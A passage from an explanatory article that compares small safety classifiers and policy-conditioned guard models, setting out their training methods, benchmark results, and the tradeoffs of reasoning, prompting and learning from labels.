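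The contrast comes from asking two questions about the same text. When a public dataset marks a text as violent, the developers pair it with a question about violence, whose answer is "yes", and a question about a harm the text does not contain, whose answer is "no". A model that answers "yes" for any unpleasant text gets the second question wrong.

Public datasets rarely separate closely related harms, so the developers also generated examples. They had a language model rewrite a harmless text so that it fell into one of 73 narrow categories but not into a neighbouring one, and then write a question about each of the two categories. In one of the paper's examples, the rewritten text encourages someone to set fire to a building while people are asleep inside. The right answer is "yes" to the question about physical violence and "no" to the question about the neighbouring category.

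In total the developers had about 54.1 million samples, of which 45.2 million were public text, 4.4 million were generated text and 4.5 million involved images. They trained one copy of the model on the public data and another on the public and generated data together. They then merged the two copies with a general instruction-following version of the same model, in the proportions 30%, 60% and 10%. Merging combines the models' weights and requires no further training. For two sets of weights a and b with an angle θ between them, the standard formula is:

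merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] b

Here t is the share given to b. The formula follows the arc between a and b, whereas a plain average lies on the straight line between them and is shorter than either vector. The developers merged the three models in pairs.

### What each stage of Shieldstral's training added

The developers tested every stage on a validation set of narrow harm categories:

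| Stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | 37.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on public data | 62.7% | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| Trained on public and generated data | 77.6% | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Merged model | 86.1% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

The untuned model caught no violations because it never output "yes". Training on public data alone raised F1 to 61.1%, although the training had not included the validation set's questions. Adding generated data raised F1 by another 23.3 points.

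F1 exaggerates this last gain, and accuracy, which rose at every stage, is a fairer measure of progress. The scores imply that somewhat over 60% of the validation examples were violations, so a model that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 77%, well above the 61.1% for public data. They also imply that the copy trained on public data wrongly flagged about 8% of the texts that did not match the question, and that generated data raised this to about half. The generated data was meant to teach fine distinctions, but at the fixed threshold of 0.5 the model missed many of them and answered "yes" too readily. Merging lowered the false positive rate to about 13% and left recall at 85.7%.

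Most of the benefit of merging came from mixing the two safety-trained copies. Merging the copy trained on generated data with only the instruction-following model raised F1 from 84.4% to 84.6%. On Aegis 2.0, an ordinary safety benchmark, training on generated data had lowered F1 from 88.5% to 87.1%, and merging raised it to 88.0%.

On a separate final test, Shieldstral scored 91.3%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes a reasoning trace before its verdict, scored 94.1%. The gap is small given that Shieldstral is about a seventh of the size and answers in one word.

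The final test reverses the design of the generated training data by keeping the question the same and changing the text. If the question is about physical violence, for example, one text describes physical violence and the other describes a related harm such as kidnapping. Both texts are harmful, so a model can't pass by detecting harm in general. The test therefore measures attention to the rule better than most safety benchmarks do.

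However, language models wrote all the texts, and another model checked the labels. Texts written to fit a category may be clearer examples of it than those users write. The models that wrote the validation set also wrote the generated training data, so the 23.3-point gain may partly reflect familiarity with their style. The developers used different models for the final test, and Shieldstral's score there was no lower than on the validation set. Familiarity with style is therefore probably not the main reason for the gain, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

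The rules in the final test were also only partly unfamiliar. The developers designed its 52 narrow categories separately from the training categories, and none exactly matches one used in training. But ten of the twelve broad groups have a counterpart in the training data, and some of the changes are modest, such as "Indiscriminate Weapons" becoming "WMDs". The test shows that Shieldstral can handle new names and boundaries for harms covered in training, but not how it would handle a rule about something else, such as a ban on promising refunds.

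Some of the detailed scores suggest that small models have trouble even with new groupings of harms. Shieldstral scored 90.8% on genocide and 91.9% on violent threats, but only 72.6% on "mass violence", which contains both. It scored 92.2% on espionage and 95.3% on terrorism, but 74.4% on "state security", which contains both. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.9% on mass violence and 91.1% on state security. The comparison is rough because the harmless and near-miss texts differ between the broad and narrow questions. Still, a small model may recognise each harm but fail to connect it to an unfamiliar heading that covers it.

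### Editing the rules

*SingGuard*, from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a family of guards with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its developers start with a labelled text and edit the policy it is judged under. They may widen or narrow a rule, add an exemption or change what counts as evidence. They then relabel the text under the edited policy, so an unsafe text may become safe, or the reverse. Some edits leave the label unchanged, which prevents the model from learning that an edited rule always changes the verdict.

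The developers also vary the policy's content, titles and numbering. The model may be given the full list of rules, a few of them, a single rule that may or may not be relevant, or several rules merged into one. For rules outside the usual safety categories, they have a language model propose one to suit a given text, such as a ban on certain behaviour in a sports setting. Other models check that the rule is general and applies as intended.

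The 2-billion-parameter model had particular difficulty with new rules and exemptions, so the developers gave it extra training from the 8-billion-parameter one. The small model writes its own answer, and at each token the large model supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible continuations. Training then reduces a weighted sum of two distances:

α · KL(large ‖ small) + (1 − α) · KL(small ‖ large)

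KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term penalises the small model for giving low probability to continuations that are likely under the large model, and the second for giving high probability to continuations that are unlikely under the large model. The small model writes the answers, so training targets its own mistakes. This method raised the small model's average F1 on ordinary safety benchmarks from 86.3% to 88.4%, but the paper doesn't report the effect on changed rules.

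For SingGuard's main version, which reasons before answering, the developers do report accuracy on 2,000 examples with changed rules, 500 of each type:

| Usual label → label under the supplied rules | Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe → safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe → unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Average | 64.65% | 74.15% |

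All of the improvement is in cases where the right answer was "unsafe". Across the two "unsafe" rows, the share of violations SingGuard caught rose from 45% to 66%. Its false positive rate rose only from 16% to 18%, so it was not simply flagging more of everything. When a new rule forbade something that is normally harmless, SingGuard still missed 43% of the violations, even though the test rules should have been fairly familiar in style, because language models proposed and checked them in much the same way as the training rules.

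### Variety without contradiction

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) relies on a variety of rules. The researchers wrote about 500 by hand and expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models. Many are unrelated to safety in the usual sense, such as a ban on offering discounts or an instruction to mention an award whenever a customer asks about reliability. They combined and paraphrased the rules to make 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules.

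For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a user and a company's chatbot. The chatbot obeys the policy in some conversations and breaks it in others, and some users try to trick it. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, much as the graders of Mu and colleagues judged one proposition at a time. A conversation violates the policy if it violates any rule. People who checked 743 of the harder training examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

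The guard gets the whole policy at once and must give one verdict, so an error on any single rule can make that verdict wrong. Suppose a guard falsely detects a violation in 1% of the rules a chatbot has obeyed, and that these errors are independent. With n rules, it will wrongly flag a fully compliant conversation with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten rules, the median in the test set, and about 60% for 91 rules, the maximum.

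This design usually pairs each conversation with only one policy, so it doesn't force the guard to read the policy the way CoPE's contradictory labels do. If a chatbot gives in to a trick, the guard may flag it for breaking the rules, whatever the rules are. *LPG* suggests that DynaGuard may have overfitted to its own benchmark, since it does worse when the rules are removed or reordered.

### DynaGuard's gains at three sizes

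Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 40,000 of their own examples and 40,000 from four public safety datasets, then applied a round of reinforcement learning. They tested the models on 543 further conversations. The last two columns of the table give the longest policy and conversation each model could handle before its accuracy fell below 50%, first without the training and then with it.

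| Size | F1, untuned Qwen3 | F1, DynaGuard | Longest policy (rules) | Longest conversation (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Not reported | 65.2% | 28 → 35 | 2 → 7 |
| 4B | 26.7% | 72.0% | 28 → 91 | 4 → 13 |
| 8B | 60.7% | 73.1% | 31 → 91 | 6 → 13 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 45 points and nearly matched the 8-billion-parameter model, which gained 12. Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of only 13.1%, even though the researchers added the policy to its prompt as a custom category.

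As with Shieldstral, part of the gain comes from flagging more conversations. The scores in *AdaGuard* imply that 267 of this benchmark's 543 conversations contain a violation. *LPG* reports 56.9% accuracy and an F1 of 23.0% for the untuned 4-billion-parameter model, which implies that it caught only 35 of the 267 violations, with two false alarms. The trained version caught 178, with 64 false alarms. F1 tripled, but accuracy rose only 15 points, to 71.8%.

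The balance of the test set also puts the smallest model's result in doubt. A guard that flagged all 543 conversations would have an F1 of 66%, slightly higher than DynaGuard-1.7B's 65.2%. DynaGuard-1.7B may well be better than such a guard at telling violations from acceptable conversations, but its F1 can't show this. Training also increased the length of policy it could handle by far less than it did for the other models, which suggests that the training works less well below about 4 billion parameters.

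A further experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model shows which training data improved performance. The table gives F1 scores on DynaBench, which is DynaGuard's own test, and on WildGuard, an ordinary safety benchmark.

| Training data | DynaBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 41.0% |
| Public safety data | 33.3% | 79.6% |
| Varied policies | 75.4% | 68.0% |
| Half of each, same total | 66.7% | 77.2% |
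| Half of each, twice as much | 71.8% | 74.5% |

Training on safety data did little for the model's ability to apply new rules, but training on varied policies improved it on both tests, even though the policy data contained no list of safety categories. This comparison is the clearest support for the supporters' claim that the kind of training matters, because the starting model stays the same. Reasoning traces do not explain the DynaBench result, since a version trained on labels alone scored 75.9%.

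### Rules the models had not practised

DynaBench is a better test of unfamiliar rules than CoPE's or Shieldstral's, because no rule in its test policies appears in the training policies. People planned each test conversation, including how the chatbot would break or keep the policy, and language models helped with the writing. In one conversation, the policy forbids the chatbot to bring up tax-haven topics such as shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a Cayman Islands firm that sells actual seashells. This obeys the policy, but a guard that only matched keywords would flag it as a violation.

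DynaGuard-8B's error rate varied widely with the type of rule. It was 1.4% on cases about industry-specific policies, but 53.4% on cases that required counting, 60.7% on those with multi-clause rules and 73.4% on those that required factual knowledge. The model did worse than random guessing on multi-clause rules, which are the most worrying category because they are so common in safety policies.

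Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard-8B on rules from outside their project. They gave it, as policies, the instructions from IFEval, a benchmark that asks models to follow requirements such as formatting an answer as a bulleted list. Another model, Ministral-8B, had failed to follow the instructions on 232 of the 541 tasks. DynaGuard caught 157 of those failures (68%) and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 successes (14%). The result is good evidence that an 8-billion-parameter guard can apply some rules of a kind it was not trained on, because neither the rules nor the correct verdicts came from DynaGuard's developers. However, these are not safety rules, and many are easier to state precisely than a ban on harassment.

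*AdaGuard* reports a similar check, testing its guards on DynaBench as well as on its own collection of rules. Its 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate than DynaGuard-8B in the same tests (76.8% against 80.1%), but it caught more of the violations (74.9% against 68.9%). Its 0.6-billion-parameter model was less consistent than the larger ones, particularly on DynaBench.

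## The view that prompts, examples and reasoning can make up for size

Training a guard to read rules takes many labelled examples, and often a bigger model to produce them. Some people think operators can get much of the benefit without new training, by giving an existing small model worked examples or a better-worded rule, or by letting it reason before it answers. They argue that a small model often has the knowledge it needs, but a bare instruction does not get the model to use it. Tests by Schick and colleagues give this some support. Small GPT-2 models that scored at chance when the prompt used the words "toxic language" did better when it described toxicity.

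A small model with this kind of help may beat a large one without it. But the large model can usually use the same help, so an operator also needs to know how much of the large model's lead would remain if both had it.

### Examples for a three-way choice

Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) made both comparisons in *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*. They tested four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-3.5 turn each of 15,869 posts about stress, depression and similar subjects into three short scene descriptions. The safe version was hopeful, the borderline version showed distress without explicit harm, and the unsafe version showed, for example, violence, drug use or self-harm.

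The models had to label each description as safe, borderline or unsafe, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The few-shot prompt had three worked examples of each label.

| Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3B | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8B | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| 70B | 66.1% | 87.4% |

Without examples, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 17 points below the 70-billion-parameter model. With nine examples, it scored 14 points above the larger model's score without examples. When both models had the examples, the larger one led by 7 points, less than half the original gap. The three smaller models scored about the same with the examples.

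The examples may have helped mainly by showing what "borderline" meant. Without them, the models had only the names of the labels, and a reader could not infer from the word "borderline" that it covers despair but not self-harm. When three labels are equally common, a model that never uses one of them can score at most 66.7%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 66.1%, just under that limit, so it may have separated safe from unsafe well and hardly used "borderline". The smallest model scored 80.3% with examples, far above the limit, so it must have used all three labels with some success. A written definition of "borderline" might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment did not compare examples with definitions.

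Pinzuti and colleagues also warn that GPT-3.5 may have left stylistic traces in the texts. If three examples of each label are enough to reveal these traces, the gain would be smaller on texts that people wrote.

Still, the result is a clear change from 2021, when the smaller Gopher models ranked comments no better than chance even with up to 20 examples. Instruction training is a likely reason, although the two tasks also differ.

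### Examples for naming the harm

The same use of examples failed for the smallest model on a harder task, in which the models had to decide whether a text was unsafe and, if so, name one of six categories of harm. The researchers tested the three categories with the most data five times, using 100 unsafe texts per category each time. The table shows accuracy without and with examples.

| Category | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B |
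|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0% → 0% | 4% → 12% | 11% → 69% | 24% → 71% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% → 100% | 100% → 92% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 96% |
| Violence and hate | 0% → 0% | 40% → 90% | 42% → 64% | 74% → 86% |
| Average | 0% → 33.3% | 48.0% → 64.7% | 51.0% → 75.7% | 65.9% → 83.9% |

The 1-billion-parameter model's average of 33.3% may not be real progress from zero, because the model could have reached it by answering "suicide" every time. That answer would be right for 100 of the 300 texts and would produce exactly the same scores in each category. It would also explain why the average did not vary across the five runs. The scores cannot confirm this, since accuracy does not show which wrong labels the model chose. In a single run on all six categories, the model also got 13% of the weapons cases and 10% of the sexual ones right, so it did not always give the same answer.

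The earlier score of zero is equally poor evidence of what the model could distinguish. A model that named the same one of the three categories every time would have scored 33.3%. The model must have called the texts safe, named some other category, or given answers the scoring program could not read.

The prompt may have contributed to the failure. It included one example for each of the six categories but no example of a safe text, which could push a small model towards calling everything unsafe. Two of the examples involve a person and a gun, but one is labelled "weapons" and the other "self-harm". The accuracy figures cover only unsafe texts, so they would not reflect any false alarms the examples caused.

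For the larger models, examples made up for size. With examples, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter model without them by 10 points, and the 3-billion-parameter model nearly equalled it. Much of the improvement came from texts about drugs. Without examples, even the largest model put only 24% of those texts in the right category, while it got every suicide case right. A scene with crushed pills could reasonably be classified as drugs or suicide, and the examples showed how the two are separated in this dataset.

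Pinzuti and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on labelled texts. Its average rose to 86%, slightly above that of the 70-billion-parameter model with examples, and it needed less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory. DistilBERT, a small older model that learns categories from labels and takes no instructions, averaged about 84% after similar training (77% on drugs, 79% on suicide and 96% on violence). The smallest Llama could therefore learn the distinctions, though not from six examples in a prompt. The results also suggest that the ability to follow a prompt adds little on fixed categories once an operator has enough labels.

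### Moving the threshold or telling cases apart

Rewording a rule may help a classifier tell violations from harmless texts, or it may only make the classifier more likely to flag any text. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two effects.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the theory to refusals by 13 chat models. This is a related task rather than classification itself. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA the share of harmless requests that it refuses, which correspond to a classifier's recall and false positive rate. The theory then defines two quantities:

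d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and is 0 when the model refuses both equally often. The quantity c measures reluctance to refuse, and falls when the model refuses more requests of both kinds. Under the theory's usual assumptions, AUROC depends only on d′, and moving a threshold changes only c.

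The researchers wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a chat model receives before the user's request. The prompts had eight aims, such as refusing unsafe requests or answering directly, and three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might only advise against helping with unsafe requests. An explicit one specified when to refuse, and the clearest also specified what to do in uncertain cases.

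Between the vaguest and clearest prompts, average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while average d′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to be statistically significant. To see what this means in practice, take a hypothetical model with exactly these averages:

| | Vague prompts | Clearest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 75% | 80% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.6% | 5.8% |
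| F1 if half of requests are harmful | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| F1 if 1% of requests are harmful | 0.24 | 0.21 |

If d′ had stayed at 2.36 and only c had changed, the model would have refused 79% of harmful requests and 6.1% of harmless ones, which is almost the same result. The clearer prompts would appear to help on a balanced test set but would lower F1 in ordinary traffic.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between prompts. Prompts that asked for direct answers gave an average d′ of 2.46, compared with 2.25 for prompts that asked the model to rely on evidence. Llama-3.1-8B had a d′ of 1.79 and Llama-3.3-70B had 2.29. The gap between the two Llama sizes was therefore more than twice the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Size explained only part of the difference between models, since the newer Gemma-4-12B reached 2.82 on the same requests.

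The result may not apply directly to classifiers. A chat model can recognise a harmful request and offer a safe alternative, which the researchers did not count as a refusal, whereas a classifier has to give a verdict. The result also depends on labels from an 8-billion-parameter model, whose final labels matched one human rater's on only 69% of a small sample.

More importantly, the prompts mostly told the models how to behave rather than what a particular rule covers. A definition or an exception can give a model information it lacks, which could improve its judgment, but an instruction to flag anything doubtful adds no such information. If the classifier outputs a score, the operator can get much the same effect by lowering the threshold. The instruction is more useful when there is no threshold to adjust.

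### Reasoning before the verdict

A classifier that answers in one word has to find the relevant rule, check the exceptions and reach a verdict before it writes anything. Writing out its reasoning first would let the model record intermediate results and use them in later steps. This reasoning should help most with long or unusual policies, where the model cannot rely on a general sense of what is harmful.

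In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested the idea at NVIDIA by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety data, with or without reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. They trained one version to either reason first or answer directly, depending on a marker in the prompt. They tested all the versions on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, some of which permit content labeled harmful in the training data, such as slurs in a game.

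| Version | F1, standard safety | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels alone | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Trained on one-sentence traces | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Trained on full traces | 84.1% | 87.8% |
| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 84.7% | 85.5% |
| Trained both ways, reasoning on | 84.6% | 86.8% |

The last two rows are the same model with and without reasoning at the time of use. Reasoning made no difference on standard safety and added 1.3 points on custom policies. With reasoning off, the model still did slightly better than the one trained on labels alone, so part of the benefit came from training on explanations, which does not slow the model down in use.

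Without reasoning, the average time per text was 0.019 seconds. One-sentence traces increased this by 35%, to about 0.026 seconds, and full traces increased it by 171%, to about 0.051 seconds. These times are short because the researchers used eight data-centre processors and handled many texts at once, so the percentages are a better guide than the seconds to what another operator would see.

DeepSeek-Distill-Llama-8B, a general model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 but had no safety training, beat the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B on custom policies, with an F1 of 83.6% against 78.8%, but was 9 points worse on standard safety. A small reasoning model used off the shelf may therefore be better than an ordinary model at applying unusual rules but worse at applying familiar ones.

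### NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guards

NVIDIA used these findings in a smaller product. According to the *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, NVIDIA trained the guard on one-sentence reasoning traces to keep delay low, and users can turn reasoning on or off. Turning it on lowered F1 from 84.8% to 84.2% on standard safety but raised it from 85.7% to 86.8% on custom policies. The closest published measure of the delay is the 35% that Sreedhar and colleagues found for one-sentence traces in their 8-billion-parameter model. In its deployment guide, NVIDIA accordingly recommends reasoning for complex or novel policies and fast answers for standard ones.

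Even that advice may be too simple. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a successor of the same size and gives its score on each custom policy separately. The first four policies in the table come from the DynaGuardrail benchmark, which is a separate project from DynaGuard, and the others come from the CoSA benchmark.

| Policy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
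| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| No financial advice | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| No tax advice | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Game development | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Arabic language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film production | 0.86 | 0.73 |

The average fell slightly on the first benchmark and rose slightly on the second, but scores for some individual policies changed much more. The game developer's rose 11 points and the film producer's fell 13. Both policies concern fiction, so a policy's novelty does not predict whether reasoning will help. Some of the differences may be due to chance, particularly if there were few test cases per policy. An operator would need to try both settings on its own examples.

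### Learning when to reason

Most messages are easy to judge, so reasoning about all of them wastes time. *AdaGuard* describes a 4-billion-parameter guard model that can skip reasoning on easy cases. Its developers, at the American bank Capital One, trained it to check a text against a list of policies and give a separate verdict on each. In its automatic mode, the model first labels each policy as easy or hard to judge for that text, then writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. Users can also turn reasoning on or off for every policy.

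The model had to learn when a reasoning trace is worth writing. Whenever it reasoned about a policy, the developers also ran it without reasoning and compared the two verdicts. They gave a reward of 1.5 if reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict and a penalty of 1.25 if it had changed a right one to a wrong one. If both verdicts were right, the reward was 1.0 for a hard case and 0.8 for an easy one. They also adjusted the score for the quality of the trace. Versions trained without the comparison soon reasoned about almost everything and were no more accurate.

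The table gives F1 for whole texts, first averaged over five safety benchmarks and a set of new policies, then for the new policies alone.

| Reasoning | F1, all tests | F1, new policies | Average delay | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 89.3% | 86.6% | 2.64 s | 116 |
| On | 89.7% | 88.2% | 11.55 s | 1,069 |
| Automatic | 90.3% | 88.2% | 7.45 s | 669 |

Reasoning about everything took more than four times as long and added 0.4 points overall, or 1.6 points on new policies. The automatic mode matched or beat it with about a third less delay. The new policies came from categories that the developers had kept out of training, but the same automated process generated the training policies and the new ones, so policies from real companies could be harder.

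Reasoning helped more on difficult cases than the small average gain suggests. The developers called a case hard when the verdicts of three other models tended to disagree. On these cases, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's F1 by 7 to 9 points, even before any guard training, but it made little difference on easy cases. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the model already had the ability without guard training and only needed to reason to use it. Even so, the finished guard's F1 was only 63.5% on hard cases, compared with 90.0% on easy ones. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, since cases on which models disagree are also difficult to label correctly.

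Reasoning also makes some correct verdicts wrong. Late in training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts for which the guard used it and made about 17% wrong, a net gain of about 6 percentage points. A second 4-billion-parameter model, from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, had a net gain of only 2 points. Some verdicts would probably have changed anyway, because the answer without reasoning came from a separate run with some randomness.

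### Whether reasoning saves anything over a larger model

*AdaGuard* also compares the 4-billion-parameter guard with Gemma-4-26B, a general model with no guard training. In automatic mode, the guard had the same overall F1 as Gemma, 90.3%, but was slightly behind on new policies. Training and reasoning together had made up for the guard's smaller size, but it took 7.45 seconds per text, while Gemma took 3.91. The guard fits in much less memory, but an operator with enough memory for Gemma would have little reason to choose the guard with reasoning.

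Other guards in the same tests gained even less from reasoning. DynaGuard-8B's overall F1 rose from 83.3% to 83.9%, but its F1 on the new policies did not improve, and its delay nearly tripled, from 2.34 to 6.73 seconds. The F1 of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard fell as it reasoned for longer, from 90.5% at low effort to 90.0% at medium and 82.0% at high. At high effort, it wrote about 1,600 tokens and took 63 seconds per text.

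*ReasoningShield* (2025) reports results for GuardReasoner, a family of guards that always reason before giving a verdict. On text from the reasoning of other models, the average F1 was 78.7% for the version with 1 billion parameters, 80.0% for 3 billion and 80.6% for 8 billion. The smallest and largest versions differ by only 1.9 points, which fits the view, but the comparison has no versions without reasoning, so it cannot show that reasoning made up for size. ReasoningShield's own 1-billion-parameter guard, which was trained on this kind of text, scored 87.5%, so relevant training made more difference here than having eight times the parameters.

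Delay matters less for a check on the user's message because, as Artificial Analysis points out, the check can run alongside the main model. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to avoid writing out the reasoning trace unless someone asks for it. A larger procedure builds the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and weighs them. The guard learns to carry out these steps in its internal activations.

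### Splitting, shortening and voting

Operators can also split a policy and ask about each rule separately, as Mu and colleagues did. AdaGuard does a version of this by giving separate verdicts, but its developers trained every mode in the same format, so their results do not show how much the splitting contributed.

Separate verdicts make some errors easier to see. In automatic mode, AdaGuard's F1 on new policies was 88.2% for whole texts but 80.1% for individual policies. A guard that flags a text under the wrong policy still classifies the text correctly if the text violates another policy, so the mistake would not show in a single overall verdict. However, separate verdicts do not stop false alarms from adding up over a long list of rules, and asking each question in its own prompt multiplies the computation.

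A shorter policy should help an untrained small model, since the untrained Qwen3 models in the DynaGuard study did badly on long policies. But it may leave out the exceptions that decide difficult cases. The reasoning can also be shortened. In the experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues, one sentence of reasoning did as well as about fifteen on standard safety, but scored 2.4 points lower on custom policies.

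Voting means running the classifier several times with some randomness and taking the majority verdict. If a model is right about a text with probability p on each run, independently, the majority of three runs is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 75% to 84% on a text the model usually classifies correctly, but lowers it from 25% to 16% on one it usually gets wrong. It makes occasional slips rarer, but makes errors from consistently misreading a rule more frequent.

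Sreedhar and colleagues ran one of their reasoning guards four times on each text in its training data to find difficult examples. It was right all four times on 85% of the texts, so a majority vote could have helped with at most the other 15%, and only with those that the guard usually got right. Its verdicts may vary between runs on a larger share of new texts. Even then, three runs take three times as much computing as one, and an operator might do better to use that computing for a larger model.

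## The view that small classifiers should learn from labelled examples instead of written rules

Moderation policies can be very long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and about 26,300 in Meta's. A policy-conditioned guard has to work out how the whole policy applies to each text it judges. People who hold this view think that is a poor use of a small model. They would have people or a much larger model label many texts according to the policy, then train the small model on those labels. The small model then only has to learn which kinds of text violate the policy, without interpreting the policy itself.

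Labelled examples can also cover cases that a policy leaves out. A rule against harassment may leave unclear whether a sarcastic compliment counts, but a few hundred labelled examples of sarcasm show which kinds moderators treat as violations. But a label doesn't give the reason for the decision. If moderators mark "Ruritanians are lazy" as a violation, the label doesn't show whether the problem is the insult, the mention of a nationality or the word "lazy". A written rule can settle this in a sentence, while a model learning from labels needs many other examples to rule out the wrong explanations.

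### Iris Content Guard

Iris Content Guard, from the company Reflection, is not given a policy when in use. It processes a conversation once and gives 14 scores, one for each category of harm. Ovalle and colleagues made it from their own 32-layer language model. They trained probes at each layer to predict violations. The probes at layer 18 predicted better than those at the last layer, so the team removed the last 14 layers. They also removed half of the experts in the remaining layers (experts are parallel parts of a network, only a few of which process any one token).

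A jury of language models labelled part of the training data under Iris's policy. On a sample, the jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. For the rest of the training data, a larger model supplied a probability for each category, so a borderline text could have a target of 0.6 instead of a yes or no.

The jury's labels were often incomplete. A text labelled as fraud might also belong under illegal activities, and treating the missing label as a "no" would train Iris to classify fraud as legal. The developers therefore excluded missing labels on harmful texts from training, except that each text could serve as a negative example for one unrelated category.

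Iris was tested on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses. The other models in this table had Iris's policy in their prompts. "Caught" means the share of violations a model flagged when it could flag at most 5% of harmless texts.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | F1, requests / responses | Caught, requests / responses | Computing per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 28.7B (3.2B) | 88.8% / 89.0% | 78.6% / 93.2% | 1× |
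| Shieldstral | 3B (all) | 73.5% / 71.0% | 40.4% / 65.7% | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 21B (3.6B) | 76.5% / 67.9% | 66.1% / 35.4% | 3.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 117B (5.1B) | 74.7% / 64.7% | 62.3% / 31.0% | 3.2× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B (8B to 16B) | 88.5% / 80.3% | 46.6% / 31.0% | 5.3× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320B (18B) | 87.7% / 81.3% | 51.2% / 48.3% | 10.0× |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B (all) | 86.1% / 78.6% | 66.1% / 39.5% | 14.2× |

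Iris beat the policy-conditioned guards by 12 to 24 points of F1 and used less compute than any of them. It still needs considerable memory, since it has more than eight times as many parameters as Shieldstral, and its developers run it on an 80-gigabyte data-centre processor.

Iris had an advantage on the test because its training labels and the test labels came from the same policy. Iris could learn how language models applied that policy to thousands of difficult cases, while the other models had only the written policy. Qwen3Guard, which learned a different set of categories from labels, had an F1 of 78.4% on requests and 73.9% on responses in its stricter mode. These scores are close to those of the policy-conditioned guards, so learning from labels does not seem to be enough unless the labels follow the operator's own policy.

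Results on ten public test sets support this. With the original labels, Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris on both requests (81.9% against 81.6%) and responses (85.3% against 82.0%). Ovalle and colleagues then removed the 16% of texts whose labels conflicted with Iris's policy, as judged by DeepSeek and GLM. On the remaining texts, Iris scored higher than Shieldstral on both requests (94.1% against 87.4%) and responses (93.3% against 90.4%). An operator whose policy is closer to the original labels than to Iris's policy cannot correct the difference by editing a prompt.

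The category Iris assigns gives some indication of why it flagged a text. At the 5% limit, it flagged 75.3% of harmful requests under the right category and 78.6% under any category. But it can't identify which part of the rule the text broke.

### Classifiers for an ordinary processor

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used distillation to make classifiers that run without a graphics processor. Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, labelled about 97,000 prompts from public datasets in about eight hours, and the researchers sorted its verdicts into seven categories. The students whose results appear below trained on the roughly 75,000 prompts whose licences allowed commercial use.

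The researchers tested the students and two sizes of Llama Guard on prompts whose labels did not come from the teacher. In the table, F1 is the average over the seven categories.

| Model | Parameters | F1, standard prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8B | 55.6% | 58.8% | 4.8% | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 54.5% | 59.8% | 11.5% | Not measured |
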